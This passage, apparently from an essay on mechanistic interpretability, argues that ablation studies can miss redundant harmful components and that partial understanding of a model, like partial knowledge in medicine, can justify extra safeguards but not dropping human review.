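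Claims that a model lacks some harmful tendency are especially hard to support with causal findings. Suppose that either of two components can trigger a harmful response, and the strength of the response depends on the larger of their signals. If researchers remove one component while the other's signal is at least as strong, the response doesn't change, and they might wrongly conclude that the removed component was harmless. If they remove one while the other is inactive, the response stops, and they might wrongly conclude that they have fixed the model, even though the response would return when a prompt activated the other component.

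A machine-like system would be easier to check for safety, because engineers could test its parts separately and rely on the results when the parts work together. That alone would not make the system trustworthy, since a machine that people understand perfectly can still be dangerous.

Mechanistic interpretability does not have to meet this standard to be worthwhile. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, as Kästner and Crook do. The comparison suggests why partial knowledge can be useful. Doctors can treat a disease once they know one step they can safely block, even if they don't know most of what happens in the patient's cells. Similarly, Gao and colleagues predicted that a model would leave out closing brackets in long lists, although they had explained only a small part of what it did.

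Doctors can't infer everything a drug does from knowing that it blocks a harmful step, so they test it on patients and watch for side effects. Similar caution applies to the model. A hospital could reasonably use the chest-pain feature as an additional alarm while nurses continue to read the messages. But to justify having nurses stop reading them because researchers had explained the model, the hospital would need evidence about the rest of the model too.
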